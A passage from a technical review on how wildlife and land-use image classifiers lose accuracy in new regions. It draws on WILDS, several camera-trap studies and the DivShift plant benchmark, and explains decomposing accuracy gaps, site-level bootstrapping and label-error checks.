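FMoW (Functional Map of the World) is a benchmark of satellite images that show 62 kinds of building or land use. It holds out years rather than regions. The training images date from before 2013 and the test images from 2016 onwards, and both sets cover Africa, the Americas, Asia, Europe and Oceania. The main score is accuracy in the region where the classifier does worst.

In the original *WILDS* results, this was 58.3% on held-out images from the training years and 32.3% on the later images. When half of the training images came from 2013 to 2018, worst-region accuracy on the later images rose to 48.6%. The train-to-train gap therefore splits as follows:

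58.3 − 32.3 = (58.3 − 48.6) + (48.6 − 32.3)

26.0 = 9.7 + 16.3

The shift accounts for about 16.3 points. The other 9.7 may be due to harder images, although the mixed model also trained on fewer images from each period.

The worst region differed between the two tests. Africa had the lowest accuracy on the later images, but on images from the training years its accuracy was 69.1%, second only to Oceania's. Africa therefore lost almost 37 points. Its small share of the training images is evidently not enough to explain this result, because Oceania also supplied few images and had the highest accuracy in both periods.

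#### iWildCam

The *WILDS* version of iWildCam has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras in several countries. *WILDS* assigns the cameras at random, with 243 for training, 32 for validation and 48 for testing. Another test set contains pictures that the training cameras took on other days. Because the cameras are split at random, a test camera can be in the same park as a training camera, so the benchmark measures the accuracy lost at new cameras, not in new regions. *WILDS* also removes test pictures of any class missing from the training set, so label coverage is 100%.

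WILDS uses the train-to-train comparison for its camera-trap images because randomly chosen cameras should be equally difficult. The original model, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, had a macro F1 of 47.0 at cameras seen in training and 31.0 at new ones. A later version of WILDS added unlabelled images but kept the same labelled images and metrics, so newer results are comparable in principle.

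Better pretrained networks have since raised both scores. Yuan, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Feed Two Birds with One Scone*, retrained a large CLIP model on the benchmark and tested it on both kinds of camera. In Kamakshidasan and colleagues' November 2026 comparison, L2C scored highest at new cameras. This 2025 method adapts CLIP using a few unlabelled pictures from each new camera. *Who Needs Labels?* (2026) shows how much pretraining contributes by training a network from scratch.

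| Model | Year | Macro F1, familiar cameras | Macro F1, new cameras | Accuracy, familiar cameras | Accuracy, new cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2020 | 47.0 | 31.0 | 75.7% | 71.6% |
| Large CLIP model | 2025 | 53.9 | 45.4 | 76.2% | 76.3% |
| L2C | 2025 | – | 48.6 | – | 77.3% |
| Network trained from scratch | 2026 | about 29 | about 10 | – | – |

L2C does slightly better on new cameras than the 2020 network did on familiar ones. The loss in macro F1 has also fallen, from 16.0 points for the ResNet-50 to 8.5 for the large CLIP model. This comparison is less certain because Yuan and colleagues give different numbers of cameras for their training and test sets.

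On FMoW, the highest worst-region accuracy in the November 2026 comparison is 52.3%, up from 32.3% in 2020. DA-MergeLoRA, the method that achieved it, also uses a few unlabelled target images, which the 2020 baseline did not have.

### Scoring all species and shared species separately

A test in a new region usually includes species that the model has no label for, although neither benchmark does. The tester should therefore report target accuracy both for all photographs and for only those of shared species, the target species that the model has a label for. The tester also has to state whether the model could choose from all its labels or only from those of shared species, which is easier.

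With one more calculation, these scores divide the gap into three parts. In an invented example, source accuracy S is 90%. The tester takes the model's source accuracy on each shared species, a_S(y), and averages these figures using the species' frequencies among target photographs of shared species, P_T(y | shared):

M = sum over shared species of P_T(y | shared) × a_S(y)

Suppose the model is 95% accurate on distinctive species and 75% accurate on look-alikes. In the source region, 75% of photographs show distinctive species, so the model's overall accuracy there is 90%. In the target region, only 45% of the photographs of shared species show distinctive ones, so M = 0.45 × 95% + 0.55 × 75% = 84%. M is the accuracy the model would have on shared species if only their frequencies had changed.

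Measured accuracy on shared species in the target region (a) is 70%. Label coverage (c) is 60%, so overall accuracy in the target region is c × a = 42%.

| What changes | Accuracy afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (source test set) | 90% | – |
| Mix of shared species | 84% | 6 points |
| Appearance of shared species in photographs | 70% | 14 points |
| Species without labels | 42% | 28 points |

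In symbols, the 48-point gap is

S − c × a = (S − M) + (M − a) + (1 − c) × a

This split is an accounting convention, and the size of each part depends on the order of the steps. If the tester starts with the missing labels, they account for 40% of the original 90%, or 36 points. The change of mix then accounts for 0.6 × 6 = 3.6 points and the change of appearance for 0.6 × 14 = 8.4, so the total is still 48. Swapping mix and appearance can also change their shares. For example, if the model's target accuracies on shared species average 78% when weighted by the source mix, subtracting appearance first gives 12 points for appearance and 8 for mix. A report should state its order, and it can give the results for a second order to show how much the choice matters.

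The sizes of the parts also don't predict how much accuracy a fix would recover. Adding the missing labels would recover all 28 points only if the model identified the new species as well as the shared ones and never confused an old species with a new one. The 14 points for "appearance" include all remaining causes, such as differences in plumage, backgrounds and cameras, and any mistakes in the target labels.

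The estimate of M can also be unreliable. If a species makes up 20% of the target photographs but has only 10 photographs in the source test set, one error among those 10 changes M by 2 percentage points.

### Reporting more than one average

The large CLIP model in the iWildCam table loses no per-image accuracy at new cameras (76.2% and 76.3%), but it loses 8.5 points in macro F1. A park that wants to count its common animals could reasonably rely on the per-image result, while one searching for a rare cat should pay attention to macro F1. Empty pictures make up about a third of iWildCam and count as a single class, so they strongly affect per-image accuracy but have very little effect on macro F1.

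A complete report gives per-image accuracy, per-species accuracy and worst-region accuracy, with the number of photographs, sites and species used to calculate each. When a developer can tune a model for only one metric, the report should name that metric, because *Improving Baselines in the Wild* found that each metric needs its own search for the best training settings.

Worst-region accuracy can reveal a failure that a good average hides, but random error biases the estimate downward. Suppose five regions all have a true accuracy of 70%, and each estimate has a standard error of 4 points. The lowest of the five estimates will average about 65%. The bias grows with the number of regions and shrinks as each region's estimate becomes more precise.

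The minimum accuracy across individual cameras is almost meaningless. Cameras in iWildCam have between 1 and 8,494 pictures, and a classifier can only score 0% or 100% on a camera with one picture. Average accuracy across locations is steadier, and *Chaos Is a LADDER* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for iWildCam alongside overall accuracy.

### Resampling whole sites

The usual standard error assumes that the pictures are independent, but pictures from one camera share a background, a viewing angle and often the same few animals. If a branch in front of the lens makes the classifier mistake one deer for a goat, the classifier will probably make the same mistake with the next hundred deer. For this reason, the standard error of 0.12 points calculated earlier for the African savanna classifier is almost certainly too small.

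The bootstrap, a method that estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, can allow for this if it resamples sites instead of pictures:

1. From the J sites in the test set, draw J sites at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Pool all the pictures from the drawn sites, counting a site's pictures once for each time it was drawn, and calculate the accuracy.
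3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results form an approximate 95% confidence interval.

For a geographic gap, each round of resampling draws the source and target sites separately and subtracts one accuracy from the other. A comparison of two models on the same photographs should use the same draw for both in each round, so that an easy or difficult site affects them equally. Fergus (2026), in *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, resampled African camera sites this way.

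Suppose a test has five cameras with 200 pictures each, and the classifier's accuracy for each camera is 95%, 90%, 85%, 60% and 20%. The overall accuracy is 70%. If the 1,000 pictures were independent, the 95% interval would run from about 67% to 73%. Resampling the cameras gives an interval from about 43% to 91%. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because five cameras rarely cover the full range of conditions in a region.

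A formula from survey statistics helps with planning. If k cameras take m pictures each, and the correlation between errors on two pictures from the same camera is ρ, the pictures contain as much information about overall accuracy as

k × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

independent ones. The table assumes 10,000 pictures, an accuracy of 80% and a correlation of 0.2.

| Cameras | Pictures per camera | Equivalent independent pictures | Standard error |
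|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,000 | 50 | 5.7 points |
| 100 | 100 | 481 | 1.8 points |
| 1,000 | 10 | 3,571 | 0.7 points |

With ten cameras, the 95% interval is about 11 percentage points either side of the measured accuracy. More pictures from the same cameras would hardly narrow it, because as the number of pictures per camera (m) grows, the equivalent number of independent pictures approaches k/ρ, which is 50 here. A tester with money to label 10,000 pictures should spread them over as many sites as possible.

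iWildCam shows the effect in real data. The original network was right on 71.6% of pictures from the 48 test cameras but on only 62.7% from the 32 validation cameras, although the designers had drawn both groups at random from the same collection. Differences in the species and in the share of empty pictures explain part of this. *WILDS* reports standard deviations of about 2.5 points for both figures, but these come from training the network three times. They measure the randomness of training and leave out the choice of cameras, which in this case mattered more.

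Resampling sites estimates uncertainty only for the regions in the test. A narrow interval for accuracy across 300 Kenyan sites doesn't show how much accuracy would vary between Kenya and Peru. To estimate that variation, the tester needs to include many regions and resample the regions themselves.

### Checking the labels in both regions

Wrong labels in the target test set can look like a geographic gap. If a share e of the labels is wrong, the errors are unrelated to the model's own, and a wrong label never happens to match the model's answer, then

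measured accuracy = (1 − e) × true accuracy

Suppose the classifier is 90% accurate in both regions, but 1% of the source labels and 10% of the target labels are wrong. The measured accuracies are 89.1% and 81%, which gives a gap of 8.1 points where none exists. Such a difference in label quality is plausible because a region with few photographs often has few experts to identify them.

Wrong labels can also hide a gap. If the people who labelled the pictures saw a classifier's suggestions first and accepted them too readily, a similar classifier will make the same mistakes, and the test will count them as correct.

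*WILDS* notes that some ecologists give every camera-trap picture in a burst the same species label, including pictures taken after the animal has left. Others label each picture separately. In iWildCam, this inconsistency affects familiar and new cameras about equally because the designers divided the cameras at random. If a test compared two countries where different teams labelled the pictures, any difference in how they labelled would become part of the measured gap.

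The remedy is to have experts relabel a random sample from each region without seeing the existing label or the model's answer. A few hundred pictures, spread over many sites, are enough to detect a difference like the one above. Rechecking only the pictures where the model disagreed with the label takes less work, but it can only raise the measured accuracy, because it misses the pictures where the model and the label share the same mistake.

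## Camera-trap classifiers tested in other countries and continents

Camera-trap classifiers have lost about 5 to 69 percentage points of accuracy in published tests outside their training region. Distance from that region predicts the size of the loss poorly. For example, one classifier trained in the United States was far more accurate in Canada than in Missouri.

### From the Serengeti to the American Southwest

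The 69-point loss comes from the African savanna classifier of Santamaria and colleagues. The classifier is an adapter, a small extra network trained to modify the output of CLIP while CLIP stays unchanged. Its 46 training classes come from the Serengeti, and its 16 test classes from the desert and dry woodland of the southwestern United States. The American pictures belong to the collection that Beery and colleagues used to compare familiar and unfamiliar cameras. MegaDetector had cropped the pictures in both collections to the animal.

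The first American test set comes from the cameras that also supplied the American training pictures, and the second comes from other cameras.

| Model | Training photographs | Serengeti test set | First American test set | Second American test set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP adapter | Serengeti | 84.8% | 27.5% | 16.2% |
| CLIP adapter | American | – | 79.5% | 69.1% |
| CLIP | No camera-trap training | – | 39.1% | 34.7% |

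On the second American set, the Serengeti adapter scored 68.6 points below its source accuracy and 52.9 points below the target-trained baseline, the American adapter. The other 15.7 points are the difference between the two adapters' scores on their own regions' test sets. The American adapter had 12,313 training pictures and the African one had 230,971, so the 52.9-point gap would probably be larger if the training sets were equal. Most of the American pictures are clear enough to identify, since WildCLIP, which retrains CLIP's whole image network, reached 84.5% on the second set after training on American pictures.

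The 53-point difference still reflects several changes at once. The scenery, cameras, light and animals all differ, and neither coyotes nor bobcats live in the Serengeti. Santamaria and colleagues don't report separate accuracy for the classes that occur in both collections, so we can't separate the effect of new species from that of new surroundings. Missing labels are probably not a cause, because the models apparently chose from the names of the 16 American classes. Random guessing among 16 names would be right about 6% of the time.

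Training on African pictures made CLIP worse on American ones. CLIP without any camera-trap training scored 12 points higher than the Serengeti adapter on the first set and 18 points higher on the second. Adapters built on two related models, Long-CLIP and BioCLIP, also did worse in America than the original models. A likely reason is that the adapter is trained only to tell African classes apart. Its score on the training set doesn't drop if it blurs the difference between a coyote and a fox, which CLIP had learned from web pictures.

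A version of WildCLIP whose training discourages forgetting avoided this loss of accuracy. It scored 43.7% and 40.2% on the American sets, slightly better than CLIP, but only 69.5% on the Serengeti pictures.

Some of the 10-point difference between the American adapter's scores on familiar and new cameras may come from harder pictures in the second set, not from unfamiliar cameras. All the American cameras are new to CLIP, yet the table shows that it also scored 4.5 points lower on the second set than on the first.

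### Naming a species from its description

A Serengeti-trained model can answer "coyote" because CLIP matches pictures with written descriptions. One part of CLIP, the image encoder, turns a picture into a list of numbers v, and another part, the text encoder, turns a description of class c into a list t_c of the same length. CLIP's original training on captioned pictures made the two lists similar when the text fits the picture. The program measures the similarity with the cosine of the angle between them,

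cos(v, t_c) = (v · t_c) / (|v| × |t_c|)

and outputs the class with the highest value. For a new class such as coyotes, this works only if the original training covered coyotes, or animals and words close enough to them.

WildIng, the model that Santamaria and colleagues propose, adds a second comparison. ChatGPT writes several short descriptions of each class, and the average of their encodings becomes t_c. A vision-language model called LLaVA describes the animal in the photograph, and the text encoder and a small trainable network turn this description into another list of numbers, l. The score for each class is

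score = α × cos(v, t_c) + (1 − α) × cos(l, t_c)

with α set to 0.5. Suppose a night picture of a coyote has a similarity of 0.30 to "fox" and 0.28 to "coyote", while LLaVA's description of it has similarities of 0.60 and 0.66. The combined scores are 0.45 for "fox" and 0.47 for "coyote", so the description corrects the error. The idea is that words such as "long legs" or "bushy tail" apply to the animal in any light and against any background.

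WildIng scored 50.1% and 40.0% on the two American sets, over 20 points more than the CLIP adapter on each. Santamaria and colleagues attribute the gain to the text, but their tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the text contributed little. "Simple captions" in the table are phrases such as "a camera trap image of a coyote".

| What the model compares | First American test set | Second American test set |
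|---|---|---|
| Picture with simple captions | 46.7% | 37.2% |
| Picture with ChatGPT's descriptions | 40.3% | 39.1% |
| LLaVA's description with ChatGPT's descriptions | 33.6% | 26.7% |
| Picture and LLaVA's description with simple captions | 47.6% | 39.0% |
| Picture and LLaVA's description with ChatGPT's descriptions (full WildIng) | 50.1% | 40.0% |

The first two rows use Long-CLIP as released, without training on Serengeti pictures. The full system beats the first row by only 3.4 and 2.8 points. Most of WildIng's advantage over the adapters therefore comes from a better starting model and leaving its image encoder unchanged.

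Poor descriptions can also lower accuracy. When Santamaria and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's descriptions with ones from Llama, Qwen or Phi, accuracy fell below 30% on the first set and 23% on the second, far worse than with simple captions. LLaVA sometimes invents details, and once described another animal as a horse. The test used 2023 versions of ChatGPT and LLaVA, so current models might produce more reliable text.

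WildIng's accuracy on Serengeti pictures was 90.7%, but that figure comes from a separate version with a retrained image encoder. Subtracting the scores on American pictures from it would therefore not show how much any single model's accuracy differs between the two regions.

### An American classifier in Canada and Missouri

The Serengeti adapter had training pictures from one African collection. In *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms*, Tabak, Norouzzadeh and colleagues (2020) trained their classifier, MLWIC2, on a much broader set of about 2.7 million uncropped pictures from 18 studies in ten American states. It has 58 classes for animals, people and vehicles, and one for empty pictures. Cattle made up 51% of the original collection, so the researchers kept at most 100,000 pictures of any species from any one location.

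The model was tested on a random tenth of the collection and on four outside datasets. For the outside datasets, the tests also measured how often the correct class was among the model's top five predictions.

| Test pictures | Number | Accuracy | Right class in first five answers | Highest possible accuracy on labelled species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random tenth of the collection | about 298,000 | 96.8% | – | – |
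| Saskatchewan, Canada | 5,200 | 91.3% | 93.8% | 97% |
| Caltech Camera Traps, United States | 218,147 | 56.2% | 74.4% | 76% |
| ENA24, United States | 5,285 | 50.7% | 64.9% | 78% |
| Missouri, United States | 5,008 | 36.3% | 65.2% | 56% |

The last column follows from the formula for target accuracy, c × a. A species without a label can't be among the first five answers, so label coverage, c, must be at least as high as the five-answer score. In Missouri, target accuracy was 36.3% and the five-answer score was 65.2%, so accuracy on labelled species, a, was at most 36.3/65.2, or 56%. The model had a label for the species but put another name first in at least 29% of the Missouri pictures, so missing labels can explain at most part of the loss there.

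Tabak and colleagues attribute the good results to the variety of backgrounds and camera placements in the training set, which let the model learn each species in several settings. They trained versions of the model on one to 18 of the datasets and found that accuracy on outside pictures rose with the number of datasets. However, each added dataset probably also brought more pictures and species, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of variety.

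The study gives no specific reason for the failure in Missouri. The pictures themselves may be the cause, since they come from a project on detecting animals in highly cluttered scenes, but the study has no baseline trained on Missouri images to check this. The 96.8% score is also a generous baseline for measuring the drop, because it comes from a random split.

A second model, trained only to separate animals from empty pictures, lost much less accuracy abroad than the species classifier. It was right on 97.3% of held-out American pictures, 94.1% in Tanzania, 93.9% in New Zealand and 90.6% in South Africa. Its error rate still more than doubled in all three countries abroad, from 2.7% to between 5.9% and 9.4%.

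### Four models in three African countries

In November 2026, Fergus reported a much milder result for DeepFaune-SSA, a classifier for sub-Saharan Africa. MegaDetector finds the animal and crops the picture, then a large DINOv3 network identifies the animal. Fergus fine-tuned this network on 52,292 pictures of 33 African taxa. The test pictures come from savanna in Kenya, desert in Namibia and woodland in Malawi, three countries that supplied none of the training pictures. A search for near-duplicates between the training and test pictures found 7,042 candidates, but closer comparison ruled them all out.

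Fergus tested three other models on the same pictures. Two were YOLO detectors, which find and name animals in a single step. They were trained on the same African collection as DeepFaune-SSA. The third was SpeciesNet, which Google trained on over 65 million pictures from around the world. Fergus developed all the models except SpeciesNet. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Species accuracy, all three countries | Species accuracy, Malawi | Animal found |
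|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFaune-SSA | 90.1% (89.4–90.8) | 89.7% (88.0–91.1) | 98.4% |
| YOLOv10x | 55.6% (53.9–57.4) | 48.8% (44.9–52.5) | 76.6% |
| YOLO26x | 54.7% (52.9–56.6) | 46.9% (43.3–50.2) | 75.5% |
| SpeciesNet | 53.0% (50.3–55.7) | 34.2% (30.3–38.1) | 97.7% |

DeepFaune-SSA was about equally accurate in all three habitats, with 91.3% in Namibia (90.5–92.0) and 89.4% in Kenya (88.4–90.5). The Kenyan pictures are from the Maasai Mara, which borders the Serengeti, and the training data apparently include Serengeti pictures. So for DeepFaune-SSA, the Kenyan test is closer to a change of site within one ecosystem. The results from the Namibian desert and the Malawian woodland are better evidence that the model works in new surroundings.

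The Namibian dataset has no site identifiers, so Fergus resampled bursts of pictures there instead of whole sites. The Namibian interval is therefore probably too narrow, and the overall interval may be as well.

At genus level, DeepFaune-SSA scored 90.3% (89.6–90.9). This score includes an additional 3,453 pictures of Cape porcupines, vervet monkeys and unspecified jackals. The model has no labels for these animals, only for a close relative of each, so an answer counted as correct if it named that relative. The two overall scores imply that the model named the relative in roughly 92% of the added pictures.

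These results describe accuracy on animals the model was designed to name. Fergus included only pictures whose label matched one of the model's classes, so label coverage was complete for the species-level score and no pictures were empty. A limit of 1,000 pictures per class in each dataset also made the mix of species more even than in an ordinary survey. In a park, animals outside the model's classes would lower the score, while a large share of easily recognised species might raise it.

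No accuracy figure from the training region is exactly comparable to the 90.1%. The classifier's macro F1 was 0.991 on cropped pictures from held-out sites in the training collection. The whole system's macro F1 was 0.902 on the new pictures, but this also counts animals that the detector missed. Many of the remaining errors were confusions between similar animals in infrared night pictures, such as impala labelled as common duiker. The model also labelled 76 aardvarks as giant pangolins, a species absent from the test.

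The YOLO detectors missed about a quarter of the animals and correctly named 72% of those they found. If they had found as many animals as DeepFaune-SSA and still named 72% of them correctly, they would have scored about 71%, 19 points below DeepFaune-SSA. Better detection therefore explains less than half of the difference in score.

Fergus attributes the whole difference to detecting animals and identifying their species in separate steps, arguing that all three regional models had the same training data. The models shared the African pictures, but MegaDetector and DINOv3 had already been trained on millions of others. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the separate steps and how much from the earlier training.

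### The animals SpeciesNet leaves unnamed

SpeciesNet's score of 53.0% has a different cause from the YOLO detectors' similar scores. According to the documentation for Google's *SpeciesNet*, the program reports a genus, a family or even just "animal" if its confidence in a species is too low or the species isn't on the list for the country where the picture was taken. Google designed these rules mainly to reduce the work of people who review the pictures.

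*Where wild things roam* (Birch and Morris, 2026) reports SpeciesNet's results on camera-trap projects that Google held out of training. The next table compares these with SpeciesNet's results in Africa. The last row is the product of the two rows above it.

| Measure | Google's held-out projects | Kenya, Namibia and Malawi |
|---|---|---|
| Animal found | 99.4% | 97.7% |
| Species name given | 83% | 57% |
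| Species name correct, when given | 94.5% | 93.6% |
| Correct species name, share of all pictures | 78% | 53% |

SpeciesNet's accuracy is about 25 points lower in Africa, almost entirely because it gives a species-level label less often. The species-level labels it does give are correct about as often as on Google's own test. For another 31.7% of the African pictures, it gave a correct but broader label, such as "bovidae family" for a buffalo. Only 7.8% got a wrong broader label, such as the deer family for an antelope.

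The broader labels are useful for sorting a survey, but they don't help a ranger who wants an alert for rhinoceroses. SpeciesNet named at most 22% of the rhinoceroses, aardvarks and roan antelopes. Fergus's test limited common species, so such animals have more weight than they would in an ordinary collection, which may account for part of the 25 points. Users can lower the confidence thresholds to get more species names, but they will also get more errors.

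SpeciesNet may have been trained on some of the test pictures. Google used pictures from public repositories that it doesn't name in its documentation, and all three African test sets are public. Fergus did not check for overlap. Any overlap would favour SpeciesNet, so its accuracy at new African sites could be below 53%.

### Why some losses are severe and others mild

Outside its training region, MLWIC2 had its best result in another country and its worst in the country it was trained on, which is the clearest evidence against distance as the main cause of lost accuracy. Serengeti-trained models, however, were less accurate farther away. *From pixels to conservation*, a review of wildlife monitoring, puts their accuracy at 60% to 70% in other African ecosystems. Those that Santamaria and colleagues tested in the United States reached 16% to 50%, excluding the weaker BioCLIP adapter. But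 the studies used different networks, and moving to another continent also replaces most of the species.

Accuracy outside the training region probably depends more on shared species than on distance. Every animal in DeepFaune-SSA's species-level test belonged to a class with training pictures, while many of the American animals had no counterpart in the Serengeti set. But the loss can be large even for shared species. MLWIC2 misidentified many animals in Missouri that it had labels for, and the YOLO detectors did badly on the same species that DeepFaune-SSA usually got right.

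Cropping doesn't explain the pattern either. The Serengeti adapter and DeepFaune-SSA both classified cropped pictures, yet their results were at opposite extremes. MLWIC2 used whole pictures and lost from 5.5 to 60.5 points. Cropping may still help, as it did when Beery and colleagues compared cropped and whole pictures from the same cameras, but its effect can't be measured by comparing studies that also differ in species and training data.

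MLWIC2 improved with each added dataset, which is some direct evidence that broader training data helps. The kind of breadth also seems to matter. CLIP learned from a huge range of web pictures but identified under 40% of the American animals. SpeciesNet had by far the most camera-trap pictures and made few wrong identifications, but it left many African species unnamed. To isolate the effect of breadth, researchers would have to train the same network separately on two sets of pictures, one from a single African collection and one from several, with the same species and number of pictures in each.

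The studies also differ in the strength of the underlying network. MLWIC2 is a small network from 2020, while DeepFaune-SSA starts from a large one released in 2025. DeepFaune-UK, a similar system for British wildlife that Fergus describes in *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026), scored 89% to 91% on pictures from outside its training data, so the African result is unlikely to be a fluke of the three datasets. Both DeepFaune systems combine a strong pretrained network, cropped pictures and regional training data, so their high scores don't show how much each of these contributes.

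## Plant and insect classifiers tested across regions

Plant photographs allow a cleaner comparison of regions than camera-trap images do, because iNaturalist collects them from many regions under one set of rules. For DivShift, Sierra and colleagues trained the same small network separately on plants from California and from British Columbia, then tested both models across western North America. The models lost 9 to 40 percentage points of accuracy outside the state or province they were trained on. The largest test on moths found losses of 10 to 15 points, but its training and test images came from different cameras and nearly the same region.

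### Plants in western North America

DivShift covers 11 states, provinces and territories (all called states here), from Alaska to Baja California Sur in Mexico. For their tests, Sierra and colleagues used 4.7 million Research Grade images of 7,607 plant species, taken between 2019 and 2023. They randomly assigned 80% of each state's images to training and 20% to testing. The network was a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. California supplied 3.7 times as many images as British Columbia and twice as many species (4,654 against 2,329).

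Each test included only species in the model's training data. Label coverage is therefore 100%, and the accuracy losses don't include errors caused by missing labels.

The table gives the change in accuracy from the training state to the test state, in percentage points. Label distance measures how much the two states' species mixes differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no species in common).

| Training state | Test state | Per-image change | Per-species change | Label distance |
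|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | Baja California | −10.3 | +5.9 | 0.60 |
| California | Nevada | −14.2 | −0.2 | 0.76 |
| California | Arizona | −23.0 | −6.5 | 0.75 |
| California | Oregon | −24.6 | −0.9 | 0.70 |
| California | Washington | −26.1 | −11.6 | 0.77 |
| California | Sonora | −26.1 | +2.9 | 0.87 |
| California | British Columbia | −29.1 | −15.2 | 0.79 |
| California | Baja California Sur | −39.9 | −10.1 | 0.88 |
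| British Columbia | Washington | −8.9 | −5.4 | 0.28 |
| British Columbia | Oregon | −16.7 | −7.0 | 0.39 |
| British Columbia | Alaska | −20.5 | −3.7 | 0.65 |
| British Columbia | California | −29.1 | −8.5 | 0.62 |
| British Columbia | Yukon | −32.4 | −10.8 | 0.76 |

Sierra and colleagues find that accuracy is lower in states that are farther from the training state and share fewer ecological regions with it. The model trained on California lost 10 to 25 points even in the four bordering states: Baja California, Nevada, Arizona and Oregon.

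For individual states and provinces, the paper reports per-image accuracy only as changes, but it also gives a score that averages accuracy over land-use types. The California model scored 72.0% at home and 41.1% in British Columbia, while the British Columbia model scored 70.5% at home and 40.7% in California. The home advantage, as defined earlier, is about 30 points. Neither region's plants seem harder to classify, so the loss comes from the mismatch between training and test photographs.

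In Washington, the British Columbia model scored 59.3% and the California model 45.7%, although the first had about a quarter of the training images. A similar flora was worth more than a larger collection. (The two tests overlap but are not identical, because each model faced only species from its own list.)

A model trained on photographs from elsewhere can still outperform a locally trained one if its training set is large enough. Sierra and colleagues also divided the dataset into wilderness and land that people have heavily modified. On wilderness photographs, the model trained on modified land scored 61.9%, and the one trained on wilderness scored 55.5%. The modified-land training set was about fifty times as large as the wilderness one.

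### Why per-species accuracy fell less

The California model's per-species accuracy rose in Baja California and Sonora, although the model did not get better at recognising plants there. The next table divides the species by number of observations.

| Species | California | Baja California | Sonora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent (300 or more) | 63.9% | 62.3% | 50.3% |
| Common (50 to 299) | 44.6% | 37.7% | 22.0% |
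| Rare (under 50) | 21.0% | 11.3% | 11.4% |
| Change in the average over all species | – | +5.9 points | +2.9 points |

Accuracy fell in every group but the overall average rose, so frequently photographed species must have made up a larger share of the species list in the Mexican tests. California's own test set includes many plants with few photographs, which lower its average. The plants California shares with Sonora are more likely to be widespread and to have many training photographs.

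The per-species column in the first table therefore understates the loss. A fairer figure would average over the same species in both states.

### A random split, spatial blocks and leakage

Sierra and colleagues also trained on all 11 states together. Per-image accuracy was 70.6% when they held out a random fifth of the observations and 66.3% when they held out a random fifth of the squares on a 50 km grid. Holding out squares instead of observations also lowered per-species accuracy from 40.5% to 37.6%, and accuracy on rare species from 21.3% to 15.6%.

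The loss of 4.3 points is half the smallest loss between states and about a ninth of the largest. A held-out square is usually surrounded by training squares from the same state, so the spatial test predicts accuracy better for an unphotographed valley than for a new state. A developer who had run only this test would have badly underestimated how much accuracy a California model loses in British Columbia.

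Sierra and colleagues point out that their state results have data leakage. They split each state's photographs by image, and an observation has nearly two images on average, so pictures of the same plant can end up in both the training and test sets. This would inflate accuracy in the training state and exaggerate the loss elsewhere.

The paper's own figures suggest that leakage has a small effect. One model used almost the same photographs as the random baseline but split them by image instead of by observation. It scored 1.1 points higher on frequent species, 2.0 on common ones and 3.4 on rare ones. Leakage this small cannot explain a loss of 29 points.

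### Different photographers

States differ in their photographers as well as their plants. To measure the effect of the photographer, Sierra and colleagues divided the dataset into pictures from casual users, with fewer than 50 Research Grade observations, and engaged users, with more than 1,000. The model trained on casual users' pictures lost 23.1 points when tested on engaged users' pictures, about as much as the California model lost in Arizona. The model trained on engaged users' pictures gained 4.9 points when tested on casual users' pictures.

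Sierra and colleagues attribute this to lower image quality among casual users. That is plausible, but the engaged users also supplied 3.5 times as many Research Grade images and covered more species.

A stronger network raised accuracy but did not reduce the loss between user groups. When trained on casual users' pictures, a ResNet-50 scored 71.1% on other casual users' pictures and a vision transformer scored 79.0%, but both lost about 23 points on engaged users' pictures. Sierra and colleagues did not repeat the state tests with these networks, so it is unknown whether a stronger network would reduce the losses between states.

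### Does accuracy fall less than the label shift implies?

The main conclusion of DivShift is that accuracy falls less than one would expect from the change in the mix of species. It rests on the label distance. Let P(y) and Q(y) be the shares of species y in two sets of photographs, and M(y) their average. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

½ × sum of P(y) log₂[P(y)/M(y)] + ½ × sum of Q(y) log₂[Q(y)/M(y)]

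The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 if the two species mixes are identical and 1 if they have no species in common. The Jensen-Shannon distance is its square root. Sierra and colleagues mostly call their measure a divergence in the main text, but the software function behind their figures returns the distance. They then subtract the small distance between the training state's own training and test sets.

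They multiply the result by 100 and compare it with the loss of accuracy in percentage points. They call the shift weakly biased if the loss is smaller and strongly biased if it is larger. Every shift they tested was weakly biased.

The accuracy loss and the measure of label shift have no common unit, so it means little that one is smaller. In the deer and fox example from the first section, the source region had 90% deer and 10% foxes, the target region had the reverse, and the classifier lost 60 points through label shift alone. The divergence between these mixes is 0.53 and the distance is 0.73, so the loss, written as 0.60, is larger than the label shift measured by divergence but smaller than the same shift measured by distance.

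The choice would also affect the paper's own results. The model trained on casual users' pictures lost 23.1 points at a distance of 0.27. If the subtracted distance was similar to that of the random split (0.08), the corresponding divergence is only about 0.1, and the shift would count as strongly biased. The verdict on the comparisons between states would probably not change.

Between states, however, the test had almost no chance of producing a different result. A model with about 71% accuracy in its home region, like the one trained on the random split, cannot lose more than about 71 points. In six of the eight states where Sierra and colleagues tested the California model, the label distance times 100 is more than 71, so a model with that home accuracy could not have lost that many points.

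The distance also seems to include plants that are not in the test. It is the same in both directions by definition, yet the paper reports 0.79 from California to British Columbia and 0.62 from British Columbia to California. This is probably because each calculation covers all the species in the training region, so a Californian shrub that does not grow in British Columbia raises the distance even though it is not in the British Columbian test.

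The paper does not report the effect of label shift in percentage points, so it is unknown how much of California's 29-point loss in British Columbia is due to label shift. The three-part split of the gap described earlier would measure this.

Sierra and colleagues also caution that label frequencies in iNaturalist pictures may poorly reflect ecological differences and may miss links between a plant's appearance and its environment. Their method can't identify what caused a loss of accuracy. For regions with few photographs, they advise testing a model on data that experts have collected.

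### Plants worldwide

The organisers of the 2022 PlantCLEF competition asked for a classifier that covers plants worldwide, then scored the entries separately on the species of each region. According to *Overview of PlantCLEF 2022* (2025), Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had some of the highest scores, while many parts of South and Central America, Africa and India were near the bottom.

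The organisers had expected this, because scores tended to rise with the number of training images per species. Tropical floras also contain more species, and probably more look-alikes, so the lack of images may not be the only cause. The scores are averages over all the systems submitted in 2022, and today's models should do better.

### Moths in public photographs and field traps

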